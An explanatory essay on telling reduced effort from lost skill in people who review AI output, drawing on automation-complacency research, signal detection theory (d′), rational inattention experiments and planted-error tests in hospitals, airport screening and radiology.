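# Telling Reduced Effort from Lost Skill in People Who Review AI Output

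## Two explanations for a missed AI error

Organisations that use AI for consequential work usually have a reviewer, a person who checks the AI's output for errors before anyone acts on it. For example, doctors sign letters that an AI has drafted, and programmers approve code that an AI has written. When the AI is right nearly all the time, reviewers often miss the few errors it makes.

Suppose a hospital uses AI to draft discharge letters, and a doctor reads each draft before the patient gets it. One draft tells a patient to keep taking a blood thinner that the ward team stopped three days earlier, and the doctor approves it. Two years ago, before the hospital bought the system, the same doctor would have caught the mistake.

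The doctor may have skimmed the drug list because, after several hundred good drafts, checking it line by line against the chart seemed like a waste of time. This is effort withdrawal, in which the reviewer could still catch the error but chooses to check less, or less carefully. Alternatively, the doctor may have read the list with full attention and still missed the error, because comparing drug lists with charts takes practice and the doctor has had almost none for two years. This is skill loss, in which the reviewer could once catch the error but would now miss it even when trying fully. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, similarly defines "deskilling" as the atrophy through disuse of a skill that the learner once had. Neither term covers a junior doctor who never learned to check a drug list.

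The hospital's error log is not enough to tell reduced effort from lost skill. The usual measure is the catch rate, the share of errors that the reviewer detects (called sensitivity in medical papers). Suppose 100 drafts contain a wrong drug and the doctor catches 40 of them. The doctor could have opened only half of the drafts and spotted 80 percent of the errors in those, or studied every draft and spotted 40 percent. Telling these cases apart requires the checking rate, the share of items the reviewer examines, which few organisations record.

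Real results are ambiguous in the same way. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the AI's incorrect recommendations, even though on average they trusted them less than the correct ones. The paper suggests that the group may have accepted wrong recommendations because they looked plausible, saved effort, or were hard to verify. The acceptance rate is compatible with all of these reasons.

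### An older problem than AI

Both explanations come from research on industrial automation. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about process plants and aircraft cockpits where designers had automated the routine work and kept a human operator for emergencies. Bainbridge, a psychologist, argued that this arrangement removes the practice operators need to take over. Manual skills deteriorate without use, so a once-experienced operator who has since only watched may be inexperienced by the time the machine fails. Knowledge fades too, since people retrieve best what they use often. Yet the operator takes over when something has gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a human, may need the largest investment in training.

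Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, turned a version of this argument into an economic model. In their simulation, an organisation with a weak automated checker finds 86.8 percent of errors while the checker works and 75.0 percent at the moment it fails. An organisation with a very good checker finds 99.3 percent while it works but only 21.5 percent when it fails, because keeping staff in practice was no longer worth the cost. These percentages depend on the parameters Gan and Gan chose and do not measure any real workplace. The model does show that skills can decline without anyone being careless, since its managers foresee the decline and accept it.

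Bainbridge's paper also contains the other explanation, that operators will not monitor a machine effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Later researchers called this lapse automation complacency and treated it as a problem of attention. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) lists the elements most definitions share: a person is monitoring an automated system, monitors it less often than they should, and performs worse as a result.

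*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes an influential 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues. Volunteers who were not pilots worked on a flight simulator with three jobs: tracking, fuel management and watching for system faults. When they watched for faults themselves, they detected over 70 percent of them. Detection dropped substantially when automation took over that job and they had to catch its failures while still doing the other two jobs. It did not drop when they only had to supervise the automation. Skill loss is a poor explanation of this result, because the volunteers had no piloting skill to lose and coped well when nothing competed for their attention.

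Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the studies that followed and also concluded that complacency appears when a person's manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention. Merritt and colleagues add that both experts and novices become complacent, and that moving attention away from a reliable machine may even be rational. Complacency is slightly broader than effort withdrawal because it includes reviewers whose minds drift unintentionally as well as those who decide to skim.

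### Why the cause matters

An organisation that wants fewer missed errors has to choose what to spend money on. If its reviewers have reduced their effort, it can change the incentives for checking or give them more time. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested a financial incentive. They asked people difficult questions about films and offered advice from an AI that was almost always wrong. In one of their five experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Those participants consulted the AI on 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27, and the share of correct answers rose from 11 to 16 percent. Among people with no AI to consult, the share was 28 percent without the incentive and 27 percent with it. The incentive therefore recovered some of the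 accuracy lost through access to the AI, but well under half. A film quiz also differs considerably from hospital work, so the result may not apply there.

Accountability seems to work in the same direction. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that operators are especially likely to accept wrong outputs uncritically when individual accountability is low. Workload appears to be a third factor, since the drop in detection in the 1993 simulator experiment vanished when participants had only one job.

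None of this restores a lost skill. *AI as Teammate* proposes bringing back the practice that the AI displaced. Bainbridge made a similar suggestion in 1983, recommending a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, if that isn't possible, time on a simulator. Practice on this scale takes a lot of time. Gan and Gan cite the American rules for nuclear reactor operators, who keep an active licence only if they work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning.

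If the hospital misjudges the cause, it will pay for the wrong remedy and the errors will continue. A doctor who has lost the skill will respond to a bonus for caught errors by reading for longer and still missing the blood thinner, or by sending back many correct drafts to be safe. A refresher course will teach a doctor who is only skimming what they already know, and they will have just as many drafts to review afterwards. Gan and Gan, citing the 2010 review, note that neither training nor instructions have prevented people from making errors by following an imperfect aid.

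### Other explanations a test must exclude

Showing that a reviewer has kept the skill does not prove that the reviewer has withdrawn effort, because a miss can have other causes.

One explanation is deference, in which the reviewer examines the case but accepts the AI's answer over their own judgement or the visible evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a mammography experiment in which very experienced radiologists judged 82.3 percent of cases correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. Their ability cannot have changed from one image to the next. Many accepted the wrong suggestion with the images in front of them, although the scores do not show how closely each of them looked. Telling such reviewers to spend longer on each case may achieve little if they still defer to the AI.

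Carried-over habit is harder to spot. It is a way of working learned with the AI, such as waiting for its cues, that persists when the AI is off. Heinlein (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Clinical Gaze*, watched German doctors perform colonoscopies with software that draws green boxes around suspicious tissue on the live video. Doctors learn to sweep their gaze around the edges of the bowel wall. A doctor who relies on the boxes might sweep less, and with the software off might miss a growth they would recognise at once if they looked at it. Heinlein did not test for this. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a possible example. People who had used an AI to get direct answers later skipped more problems and solved fewer without it than they had at the start. They may have picked up a habit of not working things out, or they may just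 have been discouraged. In either case, someone who tested them only with the AI off could easily have mistaken the result for a loss of skill.

Fatigue causes misses that have little to do with the AI. One specialist told Heinlein that the software helps most when concentration starts to wane after several procedures. Bainbridge cites vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when little happened on it. Gouraud and colleagues distinguish this decline, which comes from time on the task, from complacency, which comes from working with a machine that hardly ever fails. If a study always puts its hardest test at the end of a long session, its results will mix the effects of fatigue with those of complacency.

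The cases may also have become harder. When an AI takes the routine work and people get what remains, their catch rate can fall even if their skill hasn't changed. Bainbridge warned that automation can make the difficult parts of a job more difficult by taking away the easy ones. A change in the mix of patients can also lower the catch rate. The best-known evidence of skill loss is a fall in unaided detection among colonoscopy doctors after they began using AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) records the objection that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection.

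Finally, the reviewer may lack the information that would expose the error. *For the record*, a review of software that turns consultations into clinical notes, finds that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice something that is not there. If a draft leaves out an allergy that the patient mentioned, and the doctor signing it was not in the room, reading the draft with more effort or skill will not reveal the omission.

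### Catch rates, false alarms and d′

Even as a measure of performance, the catch rate is flawed, because the doctor could catch 100 percent of the errors by sending back every draft. Gan and Gan point out that in detection tests generally, rejecting everything looks perfect unless the tester also counts the false-alarm rate, the share of correct items that the reviewer flags as errors.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, combines the two rates. In this theory, every draft arouses some degree of suspicion in the doctor. Faulty drafts usually arouse more than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. In its simplest form, the theory represents each group as a bell curve of the same width. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, measures how well the doctor tells faulty drafts from correct ones. This is the doctor's discriminability, written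 d′ and pronounced "d-prime". The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the doctor flags a draft, and the doctor can raise or lower it without changing d′.

The formula is

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its centre, so z(50%) is 0. Five percent of it lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the centre, so z(5%) is −1.645. A doctor who catches 50 percent of errors at a 5 percent false-alarm rate therefore has a d′ of 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645.

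Suppose the hospital has a scare and the doctor becomes more cautious, flagging 20 percent of the correct drafts instead of 5. With the same d′ of 1.645, the doctor will catch 78.9 percent of the errors, up from 50. A manager who looked only at the catch rate would report a great improvement, although only the criterion had changed. The manager could just as easily miss a drop in d′. If false alarms rise from 5 to 20 percent while the catch rate stays at 50, d′ falls to 0.84, roughly half of what it was.

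To calculate d′, a tester must know which items contain errors, so many studies plant some. Even then, d′ can fall because a reviewer reads less, so a fall does not by itself prove skill loss. A doctor who reads every draft and catches 80 percent of errors at a 5 percent false-alarm rate has a d′ of 2.49. If the doctor starts approving half the drafts unread, the overall rates drop to 40 and 2.5 percent and d′ drops to 1.71, although the doctor reads the other half as well as before.

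## What each explanation predicts: a simple model of checking

To catch an error, a reviewer has to check the item and then recognise what is wrong with it. The simplest model of reviewing multiplies the chances of these two steps:

catch rate = c × s

Here c is the checking rate, and s is the chance that the reviewer catches an error in an item they check. Reduced effort lowers c, and lost skill lowers s.

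Two hypothetical doctors review AI-drafted discharge letters. Reviewer A checks 45 percent of the drafts and catches 90 percent of the errors in those. Reviewer B checks 90 percent of the drafts and catches 45 percent of the errors in those. Each reviewer therefore catches about 40 percent of all errors (0.45 × 0.90 = 0.405).

Now suppose the hospital gives doctors more reason to check by auditing signed letters and discussing every missed error with the doctor who signed. A doubles their checking rate to 90 percent, and B raises theirs to 95 percent. A's catch rate rises to 81 percent, but B's reaches only 43 percent because B was already checking nearly everything.

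The model assumes that doctors are equally likely to check faulty and sound drafts. A real doctor might skip the routine letters and read the complicated ones, and so check 45 percent of all drafts but 70 percent of the faulty ones. With s at 0.90, that doctor would catch 63 percent of the errors. A tester therefore needs to know what share of the faulty items the reviewer checked.

The model also treats checking as all or nothing, although people can read a draft for ten seconds or ten minutes. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search. The chance of having found an error after t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/κ), where κ is the average time the reviewer needs to find an error when there is one. If κ is 5 minutes, a doctor finds 63 percent of errors in 5 minutes and 86 percent in 10. If lack of practice has raised κ to 20 minutes, the doctor finds only 22 percent in 5 minutes.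 This doctor has become slower but could still find most errors with enough time. A reviewer who has lost the skill in the strict sense would miss the error however long they looked.

### When checking is worth the cost

So far the checking rates have simply been given, but reviewers choose how much to check. Let p be the chance that a draft contains an error, V the value to the reviewer of catching it, and k the cost of checking. Checking pays off only if there is an error and the reviewer spots it, so its expected benefit is p × s × V. A reviewer who weighs benefit against cost will check when

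p · s · V > k

Suppose the AI makes an error in 2 percent of drafts (p = 0.02) and checking a draft takes 2 minutes (k = 2). V is also in minutes, so V = 100 means catching an error is worth 100 minutes of the doctor's time. The table compares a skilled doctor (s = 0.90) with an unskilled one (s = 0.45). These numbers are invented too.

| Value of catching an error (V) | Expected benefit for the skilled doctor | Expected benefit for the unskilled doctor | Who checks? |
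|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.9 | Neither |
| 200 | 3.6 | 1.8 | Only the skilled doctor |
| 400 | 7.2 | 3.6 | Both |

The skilled doctor starts checking once V passes 111, and the unskilled doctor once it passes 222. A more accurate AI raises both thresholds. If it made errors in 1 percent of drafts instead of 2, even the skilled doctor would no longer check at V = 200. This is one way to explain why, as Merritt and colleagues remark, moving attention away from a reliable machine may be rational.

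Lijo works out a similar break-even point. In the example, an error takes 5 minutes on average to find and 10 to repair, but missing it means losing 600 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85 percent of the AI's drafts are faulty. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below that level, a user would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. By this arithmetic, a doctor who starts to skim after carefully checking several hundred letters and finding no errors could be making a reasonable bet, at least if 600 minutes is a fair estimate of the harm.

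The doctor decides how much to check using the error rate they believe, which may be wrong. Lijo tested the effect of false error rates on AI reviewers that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, switching abruptly from almost nothing to almost everything near the break-even point. When the prompt gave a rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment involved no people, and the prompt spelled out the costs, so it is weak evidence about doctors. It does show that a false belief about the error rate is another possible cause of reduced checking, and the obvious remedy is to tell reviewers the true rate.

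V can also differ between the doctor and the hospital. A missed blood thinner may seriously harm the patient and lead to a lawsuit against the hospital, while the doctor who signed the letter may never hear about it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this gap mathematically, with a worker who can hand a task to an AI and then decides how hard to verify the result. The worker maximises their own payoff, but the outcome also affects the employer. Access to AI can therefore make a worker less valuable to the employer, even though the worker behaves rationally and the AI does the basic task better than before.

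### How lost skill can lead to less checking

At V = 200, the skilled doctor in the table checks and the unskilled doctor doesn't, even though the drafts, the stakes and the time a check takes are the same for both. The unskilled doctor has stopped checking *because* of the lost skill, since they would now find only half as many errors in two minutes of reading as they used to.

Huang and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. In their model, workers who are poor at verifying may rationally delegate too much and check too little. Delegation is worth doing either fully or not at all, so a tiny difference in ability can switch a worker from one to the other. Because the proof concerns idealised workers, it shows that lost skill *can* cause withdrawal, but not how often it does.

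A doctor who has stopped checking may also have lost skill. Suppose a manager sees the unskilled doctor approving letters unread and concludes that the doctor has stopped trying. The manager is right, but even if a bonus got the doctor to read every letter, the doctor would miss 55 percent of the errors.

A small bonus that fails doesn't prove that skill is lost, either. If the hospital raises V from 50 to 100, neither doctor will start checking, even though the skilled one would catch 90 percent of the errors by doing so. A bonus that works can also hide lost skill. If the hospital raises V from 100 to 400, the unskilled doctor's catch rate rises from zero to 45 percent, which is a large improvement but still half the skilled doctor's rate. A tester should look at the catch rate a reviewer reaches under high stakes as well as the size of the improvement.

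People with little skill don't always give up, however. *A Check for Rational Inattention* (Howard, 2024) analysed millions of online chess moves, comparing the benefit of thinking longer about a move with the loss of time for later ones. Highly skilled players balanced the two, but low-skilled players spent too long on their moves. A doctor who has lost skill might similarly slow down and reread. The comparison is imperfect because a chess player has to come up with every move and has no draft to approve.

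### Rational inattention

The checking inequality is a simple case of rational inattention, an economic theory in which people decide how much attention to give something by weighing the expected benefit against the time and mental effort required. They make some mistakes they could have avoided, because avoiding them would have taken more time and effort than seemed worthwhile.

*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) applies the theory to a person who sees an AI's advice before deciding how much to investigate. When there are only two possibilities, such as a draft being correct or faulty, the advice never makes decisions worse on average, because what the person learns from the AI makes up for any reduction in their own investigating. With three possibilities, the advice can do harm. In one example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient whose condition may be mild,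 severe or of a kind that treatment makes worse. The advice can make the doctor confident enough to stop investigating when further tests would have improved the decision. Chen and colleagues call this "concentrated shutdown". Their doctor knows exactly how reliable the AI is and reasons perfectly, so the harm comes entirely from the effort that investigating takes.

A theory like this risks explaining everything, because an economist can always claim that a doctor missed an error because the cost of attention was too high that day. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, made the theory testable by working out which patterns of mistakes are compatible with optimal attention under any possible cost. "Revealed preference" means that the test uses people's choices, not their reports of how hard they tried. To be compatible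 with the theory, a person's choices have to meet two conditions.

- **No improving action switches.** People make the best use of what they have learned. A doctor who approves mostly faulty drafts and flags mostly correct ones violates this condition when both kinds of mistake cost the same, because they would do better by swapping their answers.
- **No improving attention cycles.** People cannot increase their total payoff by moving the attention they pay in one task to another. A doctor who studies trivial letters and skims dangerous ones violates this condition, because swapping the two levels of attention would prevent more harm for the same effort.

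When a task has two equally likely answers and a single reward for the right one, the attention condition is simply that accuracy must not fall as the reward rises.

### Laboratory tests of adjustable attention

Dean and Neligh (2023) tested both conditions in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*. Participants saw 100 red and blue balls on a screen and had to decide whether 49 or 51 were red. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could get every answer right. Participants also couldn't go home early by rushing, because they had to stay until everyone had finished.

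In Dean and Neligh's experiment, 52 people answered 50 questions at each of four reward levels. A right answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 "probability points", each of which added one percentage point to the chance of winning 40 dollars. Average accuracy rose from 67 percent at the lowest reward to 75 percent at the highest, and 81 percent of participants showed no significant violation of either condition. Accuracy varied widely between people. Some were close to guessing at both the lowest and the highest reward, while others were almost always right even at the lowest.

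The two lowest reward levels illustrate the attention condition. Accuracy was 67 percent at 5 points and 71 percent at 40 points. If participants had swapped their attention between the two levels, they would have gained 0.2 points per question at the low reward (4 percent of 5) and lost 1.6 at the high one (4 percent of 40). The swap would have left them worse off, so their choices satisfy the condition.

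The main rival explanation is that perceptual ability is fixed. In the basic version of signal detection theory, a person receives evidence of fixed quality and picks the best answer. Dean (2022), in *Rational Inattention Lecture 5*, points out that the best answer in this task doesn't depend on the prize. Someone who thinks 51 red balls are more likely than 49 should answer 51 whether the prize is 5 points or 95. If perception were fixed, accuracy would have stayed the same.

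The higher reward also raised d′. At the lowest reward, participants chose "49 red" on 74 percent of the screens with 49 red balls and on 40 percent of those with 51. At the highest reward, the figures were 78 and 28 percent. Treating the first figure in each pair as a catch rate and the second as a false-alarm rate gives a d′ of 0.90 at the lowest reward and 1.36 at the highest. The participants' eyesight stayed the same, but they put in more effort when the reward was higher.

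Dean and Neligh also tested adjustable attention against fixed perception in a separate experiment with 28 people. Participants first chose between a safe option worth 50 points and a second option worth slightly more if the screen showed 51 red balls and less if it showed 49. The difference was so small that it was hardly worth looking closely. The researchers then added a third option, worth 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. If perception is fixed, adding an option cannot make people choose an old one more often. But on screens with 51 red balls, participants chose the second option 55.6 percent of the time, up from 28.3 percent. The third option had apparently given them a reason to look carefully, and when they found 51 red balls, the second option was the best choice.

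Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026) developed a general test of whether people's capacity to perceive is fixed in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*. In the experiments they reanalysed, fixed capacity implies identical accuracy at every reward. The data contradicted this for judging the colours of balls, recognising shapes and counting dots. In the dot-counting task, people earned less on low-reward questions than they could have with the attention they gave high-reward ones, a shortfall of about 24 percent of the maximum possible earnings. The shortfall was about 2 percent when the same 81 people judged the size of an angle. People can recount dots, but Caplin and colleagues note that they cannot use effort to verify an angle in the same way.

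If accuracy stays flat when rewards rise, the cause is still unclear. Caplin and colleagues note that people may have reached the limit of their perception, or the rewards may have been too small to justify more effort. People may also have had little room to improve. In another of Dean and Neligh's experiments, 55 people had to decide whether three or four of seven equations were correct, a task closer to reviewing AI output than counting balls is. Increasing the reward from 5 to 95 points raised accuracy only from about 83 to 84 percent, and Caplin and colleagues could not rule out that the difference was due to chance. They suggest that people were already doing too well at the low reward to improve much.

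Even when incentives improve accuracy, a large increase in reward can produce only a small gain. Dean and Neligh had to multiply the reward by 19 to raise accuracy by 8 percentage points. They also compared each person's accuracy at different rewards with the predictions of the Shannon model, a popular version of rational inattention that measures the effort of paying attention by how much uncertainty it removes. In 66 of 221 comparisons, people responded significantly less than the model predicts, and in only 8 did they respond significantly more. Bronchetti et al. (2023) suggest that people may be uncertain or systematically biased about how much effort attention takes, and that experience doesn't necessarily correct the bias. So if a hospital offers its doctors a modest bonus and sees no change, it has learned very little about their skill.

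These experiments support the idea that people adjust their effort to the stakes, but most participants were students doing simple visual tasks for less than two hours. None of them had lost a skill or had an AI to rely on. The experiments also don't show how much incentives help when a task needs expertise. That question is the subject of the capital-labour account of incentives, in which skill is the capital and effort is the labour.

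### Predictions for the three tests

The model needs a third factor to account for deference. Let f be the share of noticed errors that a reviewer flags, and let s now be the chance of noticing an error in a checked item. The catch rate becomes c × s × f. Suppose reviewer C checks 90 percent of the drafts and notices 90 percent of the errors in them, but trusts the AI over their own judgement on half of the errors they notice. C's catch rate is 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.50, or about 40 percent, the same as A's and B's before the stakes rose. C also checks as many drafts as B, who has lost skill, so a tester who measured only checking and catch rates would conclude that C had lost skill too.

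Switching the AI off separates B from C. C has nothing left to defer to and should do as well as before the hospital bought the system, while B should still do badly. A should also recover, since A can no longer approve a draft unread and has to work through each case. This assumes that A makes a proper effort during the test and has not kept habits learned with the AI.

The tester can then distinguish A, who skips drafts, from C, who reads them and defers, by logging which records each reviewer opens or by tracking their eye movements. Response times can also help, especially when analyzed with the drift-diffusion model, which describes how people accumulate evidence before deciding.

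Raising the stakes should help A most. The effect on C is hard to predict, because a doctor who believes the AI is the better judge may rely on it even more when a mistake would be serious.

The table lists these predictions with the invented catch rates. The row for both causes is based on a reviewer who at first checks 45 percent of drafts and catches 45 percent of the errors in those drafts, then checks 90 percent of drafts when the stakes rise. That row also covers a reviewer who stopped checking because they had lost the skill. "Former level" means how well the reviewer did before they began using AI.

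| Explanation | Catch rate when the stakes rise | Performance with the AI switched off | Observed checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort withdrawal | Rises sharply if the stakes are high enough (40 to 81 percent) | Close to the former level | Skips or skims many items |
| Skill loss | Hardly changes (40 to 43 percent) | Below the former level | Examines nearly every item but doesn't recognise the errors |
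| Both together | Rises but stays low (20 to 40 percent) | Below the former level | Skips or skims many items |
| Deference | May rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how far the reviewer trusts the AI | Close to the former level | Examines nearly every item, including the faulty ones, but accepts the AI's answer |

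## Planted errors: measuring what reviewers catch

All of these predictions involve a catch rate, which a hospital cannot calculate from its everyday records. One reason is that errors are rare. If the AI makes an error in 2 percent of draft letters, a doctor has to review about 5,000 of them to see 100 errors. Cancers are even rarer in breast screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the number at three or four per 1,000 women screened in North America, so a radiologist would have to read the mammograms of roughly 29,000 women to see 100 cancers.

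The hospital also doesn't know about the errors that nobody caught. Suppose a doctor catches 20 errors in a year and misses 30, and the hospital learns of two of the missed ones when patients complain. From its records, the hospital would calculate a catch rate of 20 out of 22, or 91 percent, when the true rate is 40 percent. A colleague could reread every letter to find the other 28, but that would double the work, and the colleague would miss some too.

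### How to plant errors

Planting errors solves both problems, because the tester decides how many there are and knows where they are. Gan and Gan recommend it wherever natural errors are too rare, and compare it to the simulated emergencies that nuclear reactor operators practise every year. In the hospital, the procedure could look like this:

1. Choose a kind of error that doctors need to catch, such as a drug that the ward team has stopped.
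2. Take letters that someone has already verified against the chart, and put one error into some of them. Leave the others alone, so that there are correct letters on which to count false alarms.
3. Mix all of them into the doctor's normal queue without marking them. Make sure that the software holds back every faulty letter, whatever the doctor decides.
4. Work out the catch rate on the faulty letters and the false-alarm rate on the correct ones, and calculate d′ from the two.
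5. Tell the doctor afterwards which letters contained planted errors and which of those they missed.

Verifying the letters is difficult, and a tester who assumes that untouched letters are perfect will sometimes count a correct flag as a false alarm. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested AI checkers on intact clinical notes and on copies with a fact removed. In one test, the best method flagged one of 47 intact notes, for leaving out the patient's age. A doctor confirmed that the age was missing but did not think it critical.

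A planted error can also turn out not to be an error. If the tester deletes an allergy from one line of a letter but it still appears in another, a doctor who approves the letter has missed nothing. Even when the error is real, the reviewer must have the evidence that exposes it. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), for example, the researchers changed a 2.25-fold speed-up to 2.5-fold in the abstract or introduction of a scientific manuscript but left the original figure in the results, so anyone who compared the two passages could find the contradiction.

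A reviewer's score depends heavily on the kind of error planted. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), the AI model Claude reviewed short Python functions with one planted bug each. It found every textbook bug, such as a mishandled leap year, on every run. Other bugs were wrong only by the conventions of a particular field, such as a formula that splits an insurance premium over a fixed 365 days. For these, detection rates across a panel of AI models ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the model and on how obscure the convention was. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best AI system caught 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them deletions. People will have different blind spots from these systems, but a test that uses only easy errors will overstate how much either can catch.

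### Airport screening and software testing

Airports use the most developed version of this method, called threat image projection. Real bombs almost never turn up in hand luggage, so the X-ray machine adds fictional ones to the images screeners see. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how the software selects a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb and merges it into the image of a passenger's bag, matching colour and brightness. The screener decides whether the bag is safe and then gets feedback.

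The system records each screener's hit rate, which is the share of fictional threats they catch. Under EU rules, many airports require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum, and these screeners must pass a test on X-ray images before returning to work. The hit rate averaged 88 percent at the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied. As with any catch rate, screeners can raise their hit rate by flagging more harmless bags.

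Airports also use fictional threats to keep screeners motivated and attentive, according to CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018), a newsletter from a security research group. This makes reduced effort harder to measure, because the fictional threats partly counteract it.

The 88 percent may also be too high, because some fictional threats look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of the images. In 34 percent, the screeners saw either a flaw in the image, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 percent of images of loose items in trays but only 8 percent of images of bags. If screeners caught all the odd images, their hit rate on the rest would be about 82 percent. That is a worst case, since they presumably missed some of the odd ones too.

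Planted errors in text can look fake too. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a language model to insert contradictions into scientific papers, and warns that unnatural wording may make them easier to recognise than genuine errors. Human raters who read 50 of them gave lower marks for flow. A doctor who notices a clumsy sentence might flag a letter without checking the drug list. It is safer to change a single word or number, or to reuse errors the AI has made.

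Software engineers have planted faults in code since at least the 1970s, usually to measure how many a set of automated tests detects. The same method works for human code reviewers, but much of the recent work, including the Python experiments above, evaluates AI reviewers instead.

An experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), summarised in PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, is one of the closer matches to the hospital example. Twenty primary care doctors handled 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the replies contained errors. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one faulty reply, and epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately. That corresponds to a catch rate of 25 to 35 percent, but these counts don't show why the errors got through.

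### Deliberately wrong advice in radiology

Radiology researchers plant the error in the AI's advice instead of in a document. The reviewer sees a real image with a suggestion the researchers know is wrong.

In the mammography experiment mentioned earlier, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast findings. A purported AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

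| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups differed greatly in accuracy when the suggestion was wrong but were almost equally accurate when it was right, so a hospital that looked only at the right suggestions would have thought that experience hardly mattered. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* reports that wrong suggestions also misled the most experienced group, who had worked for more than 15 years on average.

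Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show what the radiologists would have decided alone. Some of the inexperienced radiologists may never have had the skill to rate the 12 images correctly, in which case their errors would not be evidence of skill loss.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compares nine readers' judgments of 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. They could evidently avoid many of these false findings on their own. Very experienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. AI can also do harm by failing to mark a cancer. In an eye-tracking study described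 in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, this lowered radiologists' median catch rate from 71 to 39 percent.

Pesapane and colleagues (2026) went further by varying when the advice appeared. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes their *European Radiology* study, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms in three sessions at least a month apart. They read first without AI, then with AI, and finally with AI plus heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI. The researchers secretly shifted 30 percent of the AI's recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but still plausible.

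When the radiologists saw the ordinary AI's advice before deciding, they followed manipulated advice in 65 of 180 cases (36.1 percent). When they recorded their own reading first, they abandoned a correct reading for the wrong recommendation in 61 of 180 cases (33.9 percent). If some of those 180 initial readings were already wrong, the share of correct readings they abandoned was higher than 33.9 percent.

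The 65 cases are ambiguous. A radiologist who agrees with wrong advice may not have looked carefully, may have looked and been unable to tell, or may have disagreed and given in. The 61 cases are much clearer and show deference. The radiologist had examined the image and rated it correctly shortly before, and only the advice had changed, so neither reduced effort nor lost skill explains the final answer. In the model of the previous section, checking and noticing had both succeeded, and the failure was in f, the share of noticed errors that the reviewer acts on.

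Some of the correct readings will have been lucky guesses between neighbouring categories. Deference can also be sensible. A radiologist who is 60 percent sure of a reading and believes the AI is right 90 percent of the time should usually switch. The radiologists in this study did not know someone had tampered with the advice.

The two rates are strikingly close. If the radiologists had followed the early advice mainly because they weren't looking, making them commit to a reading beforehand should have helped a lot. The small difference suggests that many of the 65 cases were deference too, although people in an experiment probably look harder than they do on a normal working day.

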